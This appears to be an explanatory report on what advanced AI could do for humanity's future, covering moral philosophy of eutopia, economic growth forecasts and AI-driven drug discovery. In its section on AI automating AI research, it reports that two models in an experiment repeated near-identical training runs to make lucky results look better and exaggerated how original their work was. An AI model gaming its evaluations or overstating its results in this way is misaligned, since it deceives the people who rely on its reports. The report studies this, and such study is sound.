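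Other methods give linear views more weight, which can reverse a decision. For example, a cautious plan might offer a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of eutopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan might offer a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the cautious plan, but comparing the views in pairs, by asking where each pair agrees about what is at stake, favours the ambitious one. Philosophers do not agree on how to choose between these methods, so the claim that eutopia is a narrow target is plausible but far from settled.

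### Would people steer towards it?

A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed to build them. *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether future people would likewise aim for the best future.

Today's wide agreement that health, wealth and freedom are good may be a poor reason to hope that nearly everyone will come to share the correct moral view and act on it. These goods help with almost any goal, so people may stop agreeing once everyone has plenty of them and has to decide what to use them for. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

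Moral progress since the days of slavery is encouraging but hard to interpret. People tend to judge the past by their own values, so history would look like progress to them whichever way it had gone. Some of the convergence in moral views also came from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after a long campaign by the US government.

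People might ask superintelligent advisers only how to get what they already want, even though the advisers could also correct factual errors and find arguments that no human has thought of. Politicians similarly choose advisers who share their outlook. Billionaires' giving offers little support for the idea that great wealth would make people more generous once they had satisfied their own needs. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return.

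Forethought's main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find them so strange that they would not want to act on them, or would rather not find out what they are. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same views. Even two people who both wanted to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of mind should have them. The argument for the second case works only if eutopia is a narrow target, since rough agreement would be enough to reach a broad one.

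Trade is the more promising route. Suppose that most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy, each side might get about 99 percent of what it wants. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals, describes a similar plan called "stratified utopia", which reserves the space near Earth for traditional human life and the distant galaxies for stranger projects. The same resource might also serve two groups at once, if those who value bliss and those who value wisdom created minds that had both.

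Trade works less well between groups that all want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who did care handed over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Trade can also protect a moral view only if someone who holds it has something to trade. If a small group ruled, the best views might have no one to bargain for them.

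Forethought thinks a mostly-great future is unlikely unless at least some people aim for one. People looking after themselves can make their country richer, as Adam Smith's butcher and baker did, but they would have little reason to create happy lives from which they gained nothing, and self-interest might lead them to create unhappy servants.

In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10 percent, and he later settled on 5 to 10 percent. These estimates are judgements, not model outputs, and a tenfold revision within a few years suggests how uncertain they are.

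### Survival and the quality of the future

The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance that humanity avoids extinction and similar catastrophes this century, and *F* is the expected value of the future if it does. MacAskill uses 80 percent for *S* and 10 percent for *F*, which gives 8 percent. Eliminating the 20 percent risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 percent. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 percent would have the same effect, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10.

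| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future given survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 0.25 points | 90 points | 361 |
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 80 percent | 50 percent | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80 percent | 90 percent | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

MacAskill gives the first two cases. The other two apply the same formula for someone more easygoing, and in the last one survival becomes the larger problem. So the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether *F* is low.

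The arithmetic compares only the size of the problems. MacAskill thinks improving the quality of the future is probably harder than preventing catastrophe, so he isn't confident that it deserves more effort. The arithmetic also leaves out special duties to people alive now, most of whom would die in an extinction. But a world that barely escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so saving it may secure a poorer future than the average suggests, which supports MacAskill's case for improving the future's quality.

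### The easygoing liberal's reply

An easygoing liberal can answer that what matters is whether people get to live the lives they want. If they are happy, free and safe, their exact choices make little difference, and leaving galaxies empty wrongs nobody. On this view, common-sense utopia is at least mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill partly explain this intuition by comparing it to the hedonic treadmill. People often believe that one more achievement would make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their standards once they have it. A perfect society may seem just out of reach for the same reason. But the comparison can also support the liberal. If people in a wonderful world became dissatisfied only because they were used to it, their dissatisfaction would not show that the world lacked anything.

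The liberal does have to accept some odd results. If a view subtracts bad from good before applying a ceiling, one small addition can turn a universe it rates as worthless into one it rates as mostly great. But a linear view implies that a tiny chance of a vast civilisation is better than a guaranteed paradise, which most people will probably find harder to believe. Moorhouse gives the easygoing view some credit. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he described someone who cares mainly about their own part of the universe and needs the rest only to avoid moral horrors. He thought such views less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed". A small share of all resources could also be enough to satisfy them.

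Other critics doubt that anyone should put numbers on the value of the future. The gamble method assumes that people can consistently rank any two futures, including risky ones. But someone might reasonably think that a small, devout society is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a vast, pleasure-loving one. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge such views and mostly set them aside. One reader in the thread shared MacAskill's pessimism but was reluctant to give a figure, being very unsure how to quantify the value of the future. People who reject such numbers can still sensibly worry that a rich society might treat digital minds badly, but it makes much less sense for them to say that this matters 36 times as much as extinction.

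Percentages can also mislead by making a good future sound barren. Moorhouse argued in the thread that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still hold more joy, freedom and discovery than people have enjoyed in all of history so far.

### Utopias, small reforms and many communities

If nobody can describe the best future, it is unclear what people should aim for. During the Cold War, Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin argued that the pursuit of utopia led to concentration camps and the Gulag, because creating a new society required violence and repression. Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", or fixing the worst problems one at a time. Bell (2022), in *Remaking the Anthropocene*, recounts their argument but believes utopian thinking has never been more necessary.

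A reader in the discussion thread defends something close to Popper's approach. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a small island, but the reader would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps improving and probably ends up somewhere very good. By Forethought's own estimates, even a society that aims for eutopia will probably miss it. People may also find it easier to agree on what to fix than on what to aim for. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* thinks human values converge more on what to avoid than on what to seek.

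However, piecemeal reform works less well when big problems arrive together. MacAskill asks whether society should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who looks only for the most urgent problem might choose the cures every time, and a series of such choices, each sensible in the short term, could close off better futures.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a "framework for utopia" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Many communities would pursue their own ideals, nobody could impose theirs on others, and people could leave any community they disliked. In MacAskill's version, free choice would let the best societies win out over time. The idea fits easygoing liberalism well and requires no agreement about the good life.

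Somebody has to protect people's right to leave their communities. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that this protector would have to be stronger than any community, and that nobody could leave its authority. Advanced AI would make the protector's job harder. A community could create digital minds that never wanted to leave, however badly their lives went, so the protector might have to control what kinds of mind people could make. Communities that grew or recruited fastest might also displace the rest without forcing anyone. And the right to leave does nothing for people who never come into existence, which matters greatly on the total view.

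### Reflection, extrapolated preferences and viatopia

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, debates what the most flourishing society would be before making irreversible choices. With AI to help, it might not last very long, though somebody would have to decide when it was over. But reducing the risk of catastrophe to almost nothing would probably take permanent decisions about world government, space and AI, which are the very decisions that should wait until after the reflection.

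The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving much of this work to an AI, which would figure out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would need strong agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to act, but less to block something. If it found no agreement, it should fail visibly instead of forcing an answer. A "Last Judge" could also veto the result.

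These safeguards would help only if they worked as intended. People could not easily check whether the AI had extrapolated their wishes correctly or quietly changed them. The AI's designers would also have to decide whether animals and digital minds counted. Forethought's doubts about moral convergence apply here because different ways of idealising someone's preferences could lead to different results. Giving each person an AI that extrapolated their own wishes would avoid the need for global agreement, but these AIs might miss mistakes that everyone was making.

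Viatopia, MacAskill's halfway stage, is broader than any of these proposals. His Forethought essay defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60 percent chance of a eutopia worth 0.9 of that future would qualify, since 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.54. The illustrative figures in *Better Futures* put the present world at 0.08, so its expected value would have to rise more than sixfold to qualify.

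MacAskill works out what such a society needs by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The primary goods of a whole society might include scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. MacAskill adds conditions for using them well, such as debates in which better arguments tend to win.

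Much of this resembles ordinary good government, and people with very different ideals could support it. It is less clear whether it could last. A society that wanted to keep its options open would need rules against closing them, and those rules would limit later generations. The *Mapping* survey suggests treating the rules like a constitution, hard but possible to amend. It also finds that most positive visions, including viatopia, include too little detail about how to get through the dangerous period when AI is advancing quickly and it is unsettled who will hold power. MacAskill's question about whether to speed up AI or slow it down arises in that period, and it can't be answered from the definition of viatopia. The answer depends on how much risk each course would add and how much wisdom a delay would bring.

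## How fast output could grow

The first difference between modest gains and a golden age is how fast output grows. Economists have surveyed experts and built models to estimate that growth, and AI companies and government agencies publish some data on what AI already does. Nearly all of this evidence is about the United States, and so far it does not rule out either outcome.

### What economists and forecasters expect

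Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Ezra Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela at the Forecasting Research Institute. One co-author, Philip Trammell, expects full automation to increase inequality sharply. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the research.

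Respondents took about eight hours on average. They first forecast the economy given everything they believed about AI and other trends, and then forecast it again under three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
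- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

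The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, compared with about 2 percent in most government and private forecasts. These figures are for total output, so growth per person would be slightly lower. The last two columns of the table use the survey's medians for the late 2020s and late 2040s and assume a steady change between those periods.

| Group | Growth in the late 2040s, main forecast | Growth in the late 2040s, rapid scenario | Output in 2050 relative to 2025, main forecast | Output in 2050 relative to 2025, rapid scenario |
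|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.0 times | 3.0 times |

Only the AI experts' forecast for the rapid scenario comes close to a golden age. Economists expected something more like the boom of the 1990s. The United States last grew by more than 3.5 percent a year over a whole decade between 1992 and 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists also expected the gains to be unequal. In the rapid scenario, the median economist thought that only 55 percent of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050, down from about 62 percent now, and that the richest tenth of households would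 own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023.

The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. For the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be above 7 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be below 1 percent. The sample is also small. Karger and Kuusela's team invited 4,866 experts, and fewer than 150 finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, although correcting for this made little difference. People willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may also have unusual views about AI, which is harder to correct for.

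### Why economists expect so little from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues found that their experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so further progress in AI might not bring their views much closer together. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued instead that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

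Economists most often explained their caution by saying that AI would be adopted slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers were. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce output in the rapid scenario.

Even so, the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is very cautious, putting output in 2050 only 25 percent above their main forecast. In the weak-link model, unlimited free cognitive work would by itself raise output by between 19 and 48 percent, and the rapid scenario adds capable robots. A smaller workforce explains part of the low forecast, since output per member of the workforce would be about a third higher than in the main forecast. To explain the rest, the economists would have to expect very slow adoption or bottlenecks that last well into the 2040s.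 This is possible, but it would mean that companies left cheap and reliable machines unused for many years, or that the machines were of little use without something else that remained scarce.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues modelled three scenarios, two of them milder than the extreme one, which leaves workers' total pay almost unchanged. The scenarios show what would follow from different assumptions, and the paper does not give their likelihoods. Anthropic published it in September 2026, and its own economists wrote it, including Charles Jones, who also helped build the weak-link model. Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

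Three numbers largely determine how much AI raises productivity in the model. The first, *m*, is the share of workers' tasks that AI can help with or take over. The second, *d*, is how often people actually use AI for those tasks. The third, *a*, is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain each time they do. Labour earns about 60 percent of income, so the gain in total factor productivity is roughly

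0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*.

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by 2030, people use it 40 percent of the time, and *a* is 0.45, a gain of 57 percent per use. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect (*m*) | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
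| How often people use AI for them (*d*) | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain per use | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of all workers' tasks done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |

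Without AI, the model economy grows by 2 percent a year, so the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point. Each of the three numbers is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the formula multiplies them, so the productivity gain is 20 times as large. People who disagree only moderately about each number can therefore forecast very different growth rates.

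Output rises by more than productivity because investors respond to higher returns by building more data centres and equipment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Output would be 21 percent higher if investors responded much less strongly, and 43 percent higher if they supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the usual return.

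In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent in the final year. It averages about 10 percent a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, which raises output by 40 percent in total. Incomes would still be far from tripling, so a golden age would require fast growth to continue well beyond 2030. The model covers only cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of employment. Growth would therefore probably slow once AI had taken over most of that work, unless robots took over physical work or AI kept getting much better at the tasks it already did.

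Even in the extreme scenario, automated research makes the stock of useful ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030, because physical experiments hold research back and extra research takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues left out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce explosive growth, and they say this estimate is probably too low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that several reviewers agreed, and it lists the criticisms that remain open. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

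In the extreme scenario, growth averages about 8 percent a year in the second half of the 2020s. The median economist in the survey expected 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario, even though the AI in that scenario is more capable. The main reason for the gap is probably adoption, since Korinek and colleagues assume that people will use AI for 60 percent of the tasks it can do.

Members of the public gave similarly mismatched answers. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When put into the model, the typical person's answers imply growth of 5.3 percent. A few months earlier, Karger and Kuusela's team had asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, and they expected 2.4 percent. The samples differ, but the gap is large. People who forecast growth directly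 may rely too much on the past, and the model may convert optimistic guesses about AI into too much growth.

### Adoption and productivity so far

In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. These figures overstate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if its staff use AI for only a few tasks. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI could affect 14 percent of workers' tasks and that people use it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks.

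Measurements of how much AI helps also vary. Trials and studies of leading firms suggest productivity gains of about 35 to 57 percent per task, while an estimate based on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude suggests a fivefold gain. The second estimate is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at and may spend time checking its answers afterwards. The extreme scenario assumes that the gap between these estimates will partly close by 2030.

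With the mid-2026 figures, the formula implies that AI had raised US productivity by about 0.3 percent in total. Productivity normally grows by about 1 percent a year, so such a small effect would be practically invisible in national statistics. Karger and colleagues report average growth of 0.97 percent a year over the five years to 2025. All three of Anthropic's scenarios fit this record, and they hardly diverge before 2028. The lack of a productivity boom so far is therefore very weak evidence that AI's gains will be modest.

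### How much AI research AI can do

Faster growth might show up first inside AI companies, where AI does a growing part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October, agents used by the company's own staff completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a survey, staff said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months.

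OpenAI acknowledges in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, although some researchers said they had developed ideas with an agent.

According to the same article, OpenAI found that leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an index that combines many tests of ability. The research group Epoch AI had estimated 14 points a year since late 2024. Improvement thus sped up by about a sixth, while the work agents did per researcher grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each calendar day. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the index. It may also understate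 the agents' effect, since new models take months to develop and much of the agents' work in October will benefit only later ones. But it fits the idea that weak links limit research too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists computing power and tasks that are hard to automate as possible limits.

Tests of whole research projects have gone less well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. With an adjustment for training time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques.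 Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would make their methods look better, and exaggerated how original their work was.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher, but its training data probably included the human method. It still did not match the published result, which suggests that AI has difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but is improving exceptionally fast.

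R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a similar test. Agents spent up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers then judged the results. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the judges rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents were bad at recognising dead ends and at deciding which ideas to give more computing power. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges may have preferred their own way of answering the question.

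OpenAI's figures and these tests are compatible, because an agent can finish half of the short tasks people give it and still be unable to choose the right tasks for itself. OpenAI's figures measure how useful AI is to expert researchers, while the tests measure whether it can replace them, which is closer to what models of explosive growth require. The evidence on usefulness also depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls these disclosures patchy and recommends that governments find ways to get better information.

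### AI researchers' odds of a very good outcome

AI researchers tend to be more optimistic about AI's long-run effects than economists are about growth, but many also see serious dangers. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, while 59 percent of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

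These answers are weak evidence about growth, because a researcher might expect an extremely good outcome from better medicine or wiser government, or expect rapid growth followed by catastrophe. The survey dates from 2023, before most of the progress described above. Still, it shows that researchers who are pessimistic on balance often take the possibility of a very good future seriously.

### What to watch before 2030

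Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI improves and spreads, and how much productivity it adds (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The table's figures for productivity and workers' income come from the modest and extreme scenarios. The other rows follow from the disputes about research and robots.

| Sign | Favours modest gains | Favours much faster growth |
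|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity in 2029 | Grows by about 1.2 percent | Grows by up to 7 percent |
| Labour's share of income in 2030 | Stays above 59 percent | Falls towards 45 percent |
| AI research | Agents do more work, but models improve at the same pace | Agents match new human methods unaided, and models improve faster each year |
| Physical work | Robots stay in factories and a few simple jobs | Cheap robots work in ordinary homes and on building sites |

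Productivity would be a better sign than output, because building data centres adds to output before anyone has used them to produce more. A construction boom could therefore look like faster growth. Even productivity is hard to interpret over a year or two. Productivity growth rose by about 0.65 points a year during the late 1990s computer boom and later fell back. A similar increase could be either a temporary boom or the beginning of Anthropic's substantial scenario, in which productivity grows by 2.3 percent in 2029. A recession or a financial crisis could also hide the effects of AI for a while.

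Several years of productivity growth above 3 percent, with AI spreading from office work to physical work, would make it very unlikely that AI brings only modest gains. Weak growth until 2030 would be evidence against explosive growth soon, but weaker evidence against a golden age by the 2050s, because companies might still be learning to use what AI could already do. If robots had also made little progress by 2030, a golden age within a generation would look much less likely.

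## How much longer and healthier lives could become

Better health could raise welfare more than higher incomes would, but output statistics would leave out most of the gain. If people lived 100 healthy years instead of 80 on the same yearly income, they would live a quarter longer, but output per head would stay the same. A cheap pill that replaced years of hospital treatment could even lower measured output. How much health improves depends on how fast AI can produce treatments that work in people and how many people receive them.

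### Amodei's medical predictions

Amodei forecasts a century of medical progress in a decade because he expects more frequent discoveries that open whole fields, such as mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He predicts reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, though bacteria that evolve quickly in hospitals might be an exception. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 percent or more. He also thinks medicine could probably prevent Alzheimer's disease but might not reverse the damage in people who already have it.

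He also thinks most mental illness is curable through some combination of new drugs, tools that adjust brain circuits, better theories of how the brain learns, and AI coaching. Curing depression or schizophrenia would probably add less to average lifespan than curing heart disease, but it could add as much to welfare, because hundreds of millions of people with such conditions have a very low quality of life.

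Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and he says this trend would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, death rates would fall by 87 percent in a hundred years. The 95 percent fall in his forecast would take 148 years, so AI would have to deliver more than a century of progress against cancer.

Amodei made a bolder prediction in November 2026. In a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. His earlier essay had counted only from the arrival of powerful AI, and had allowed for some rare cancers to persist. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the new timeline impossible. Jeff Leiden, the executive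 chairman of the drug company Vertex, called such projections "complete BS". According to The Free Press Journal's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms, and none had independently produced a viable drug. Leiden's experience is weak evidence about future AI that could do all of a biologist's work. The time it takes to test drugs in people is a stronger objection, because it would apply however clever the AI was.

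### From idea to treatment

A new drug has to pass through several stages. In the table, the averages for laboratory work come from ASPE, a research office in the US health department. The figures for human trials come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Stage | Purpose | Time | Share of drugs that move on | How AI could help |
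|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Find a target in the body and a molecule that acts on it | 31 months | Not given | Choose targets and design molecules faster |
| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | 70 percent | Design safer molecules |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 33 percent | Predict which targets matter in humans |
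| Phase 3 | Confirm benefits and side effects in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 percent | Find suitable patients and improve trial design |

Regulators then review the results. The whole clinical process takes much longer than the trials, because companies also have to recruit patients and prepare for the next phase. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median at 10 years in 2025. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that total development times were as long as at any point in the past decade, and that slow recruitment was an important cause.

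Most drugs fail in clinical trials, and multiplying the shares in the table gives about a 6 percent chance of getting through all three phases. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* similarly reports that 6.7 percent of programmes entering Phase 1 led to approval in data for 2014 to 2023. The rate was 10.4 percent in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* gives a higher figure, about 12 percent. Part of the gap may come from counting methods, since In Vivo's data count a drug once for each disease that companies test it against.

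AI has so far saved the most time in the laboratory. The drug company Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to go from identifying a target to choosing its lung drug rentosertib as a candidate, a step that usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. But laboratory and animal work takes an average of 31 months and the clinical phase 95, according to ASPE. Cutting the laboratory and animal work to six months would shorten the whole process by only a fifth.

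Reducing failures would help more, because doubling the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 would yield twice as many new treatments from the same number of trials. Companies are trying to raise that share by simulating trials before running them. KSL reports that one start-up, BioinvestGPT, correctly predicted five of six recent trial results, including the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy. Six trials are too few to show much, and the start-up wrongly predicted that another Novartis drug would reduce heart attacks and strokes.

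Testing more drug candidates would be expensive. The industry already spends about $140 billion a year on human trials. Ten times as many trials would cost about $1.4 trillion a year at current prices and would need ten times as many patients.

### How drugs designed with AI have performed

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Such drugs have done well in Phase 1 trials, but their success rate in Phase 2 is about the industry's usual one. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 passed Phase 2. One explanation, from *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is that Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, which AI is good at predicting, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps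 patients, which depends on biology that AI does not yet predict well.

Even the Phase 1 advantage may be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

More recent figures conflict. Roland found that small companies using AI had a 75 percent success rate in Phase 1, well above similar companies, but no advantage in Phase 2. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 percent of drugs from AI-focused companies advance from Phase 2, compared with 29 percent across the industry. Both samples are small. The earlier count's 40 percent success rate, based on only ten drugs, is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from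 about 12 to 74 percent.

Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI's abilities, because AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a 12-week Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to patients. The drug's developer, Insilico, began Phase 3 in September 2026, with 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial will run until the end of 2029, so this phase will take about twice as long as the AI-assisted search for the drug.

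Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is closer to approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. In two Phase 3 trials, Takeda (2026) found that 71 and 69 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 and 13 percent on placebo and about 30 percent on an older pill. The drug is a disputed example of AI design. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its research president rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even a successful drug like this one will have taken about seven years to reach an FDA decision.

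There have also been failures. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit. New drugs often fail, so a few failures do not show that AI's candidates are worse than others.

### Could better drugs make trials faster?

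Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID within nine months, and he thinks drugs with large effects could normally go from start to finish in about a year.

The statistics support part of this. In a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

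*n* = 16/*d*²,

where *d* is the drug's benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while one four times as effective needs only 25.

Detecting rare side effects still requires large trials. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. A few dozen patients would have been enough to show that zasocitinib works, but Takeda tested it in nearly 3,000. Over 16 weeks, 3.0 percent of patients on the drug had serious medical problems of any kind, compared with under 1 percent on placebo. A very small trial could easily have missed that difference, whether or not the drug caused it.

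Some diseases also develop slowly. COVID infections were so common that the vaccine trials produced results within months, whereas a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's may have to follow healthy people for years. Amodei's one-year trials are plausible for powerful treatments of fast-moving diseases, but much less so for preventing slow ones.

### The CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its AI model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) describes the system as a possible new way to edit genes. Such tools are central to Amodei's forecast.

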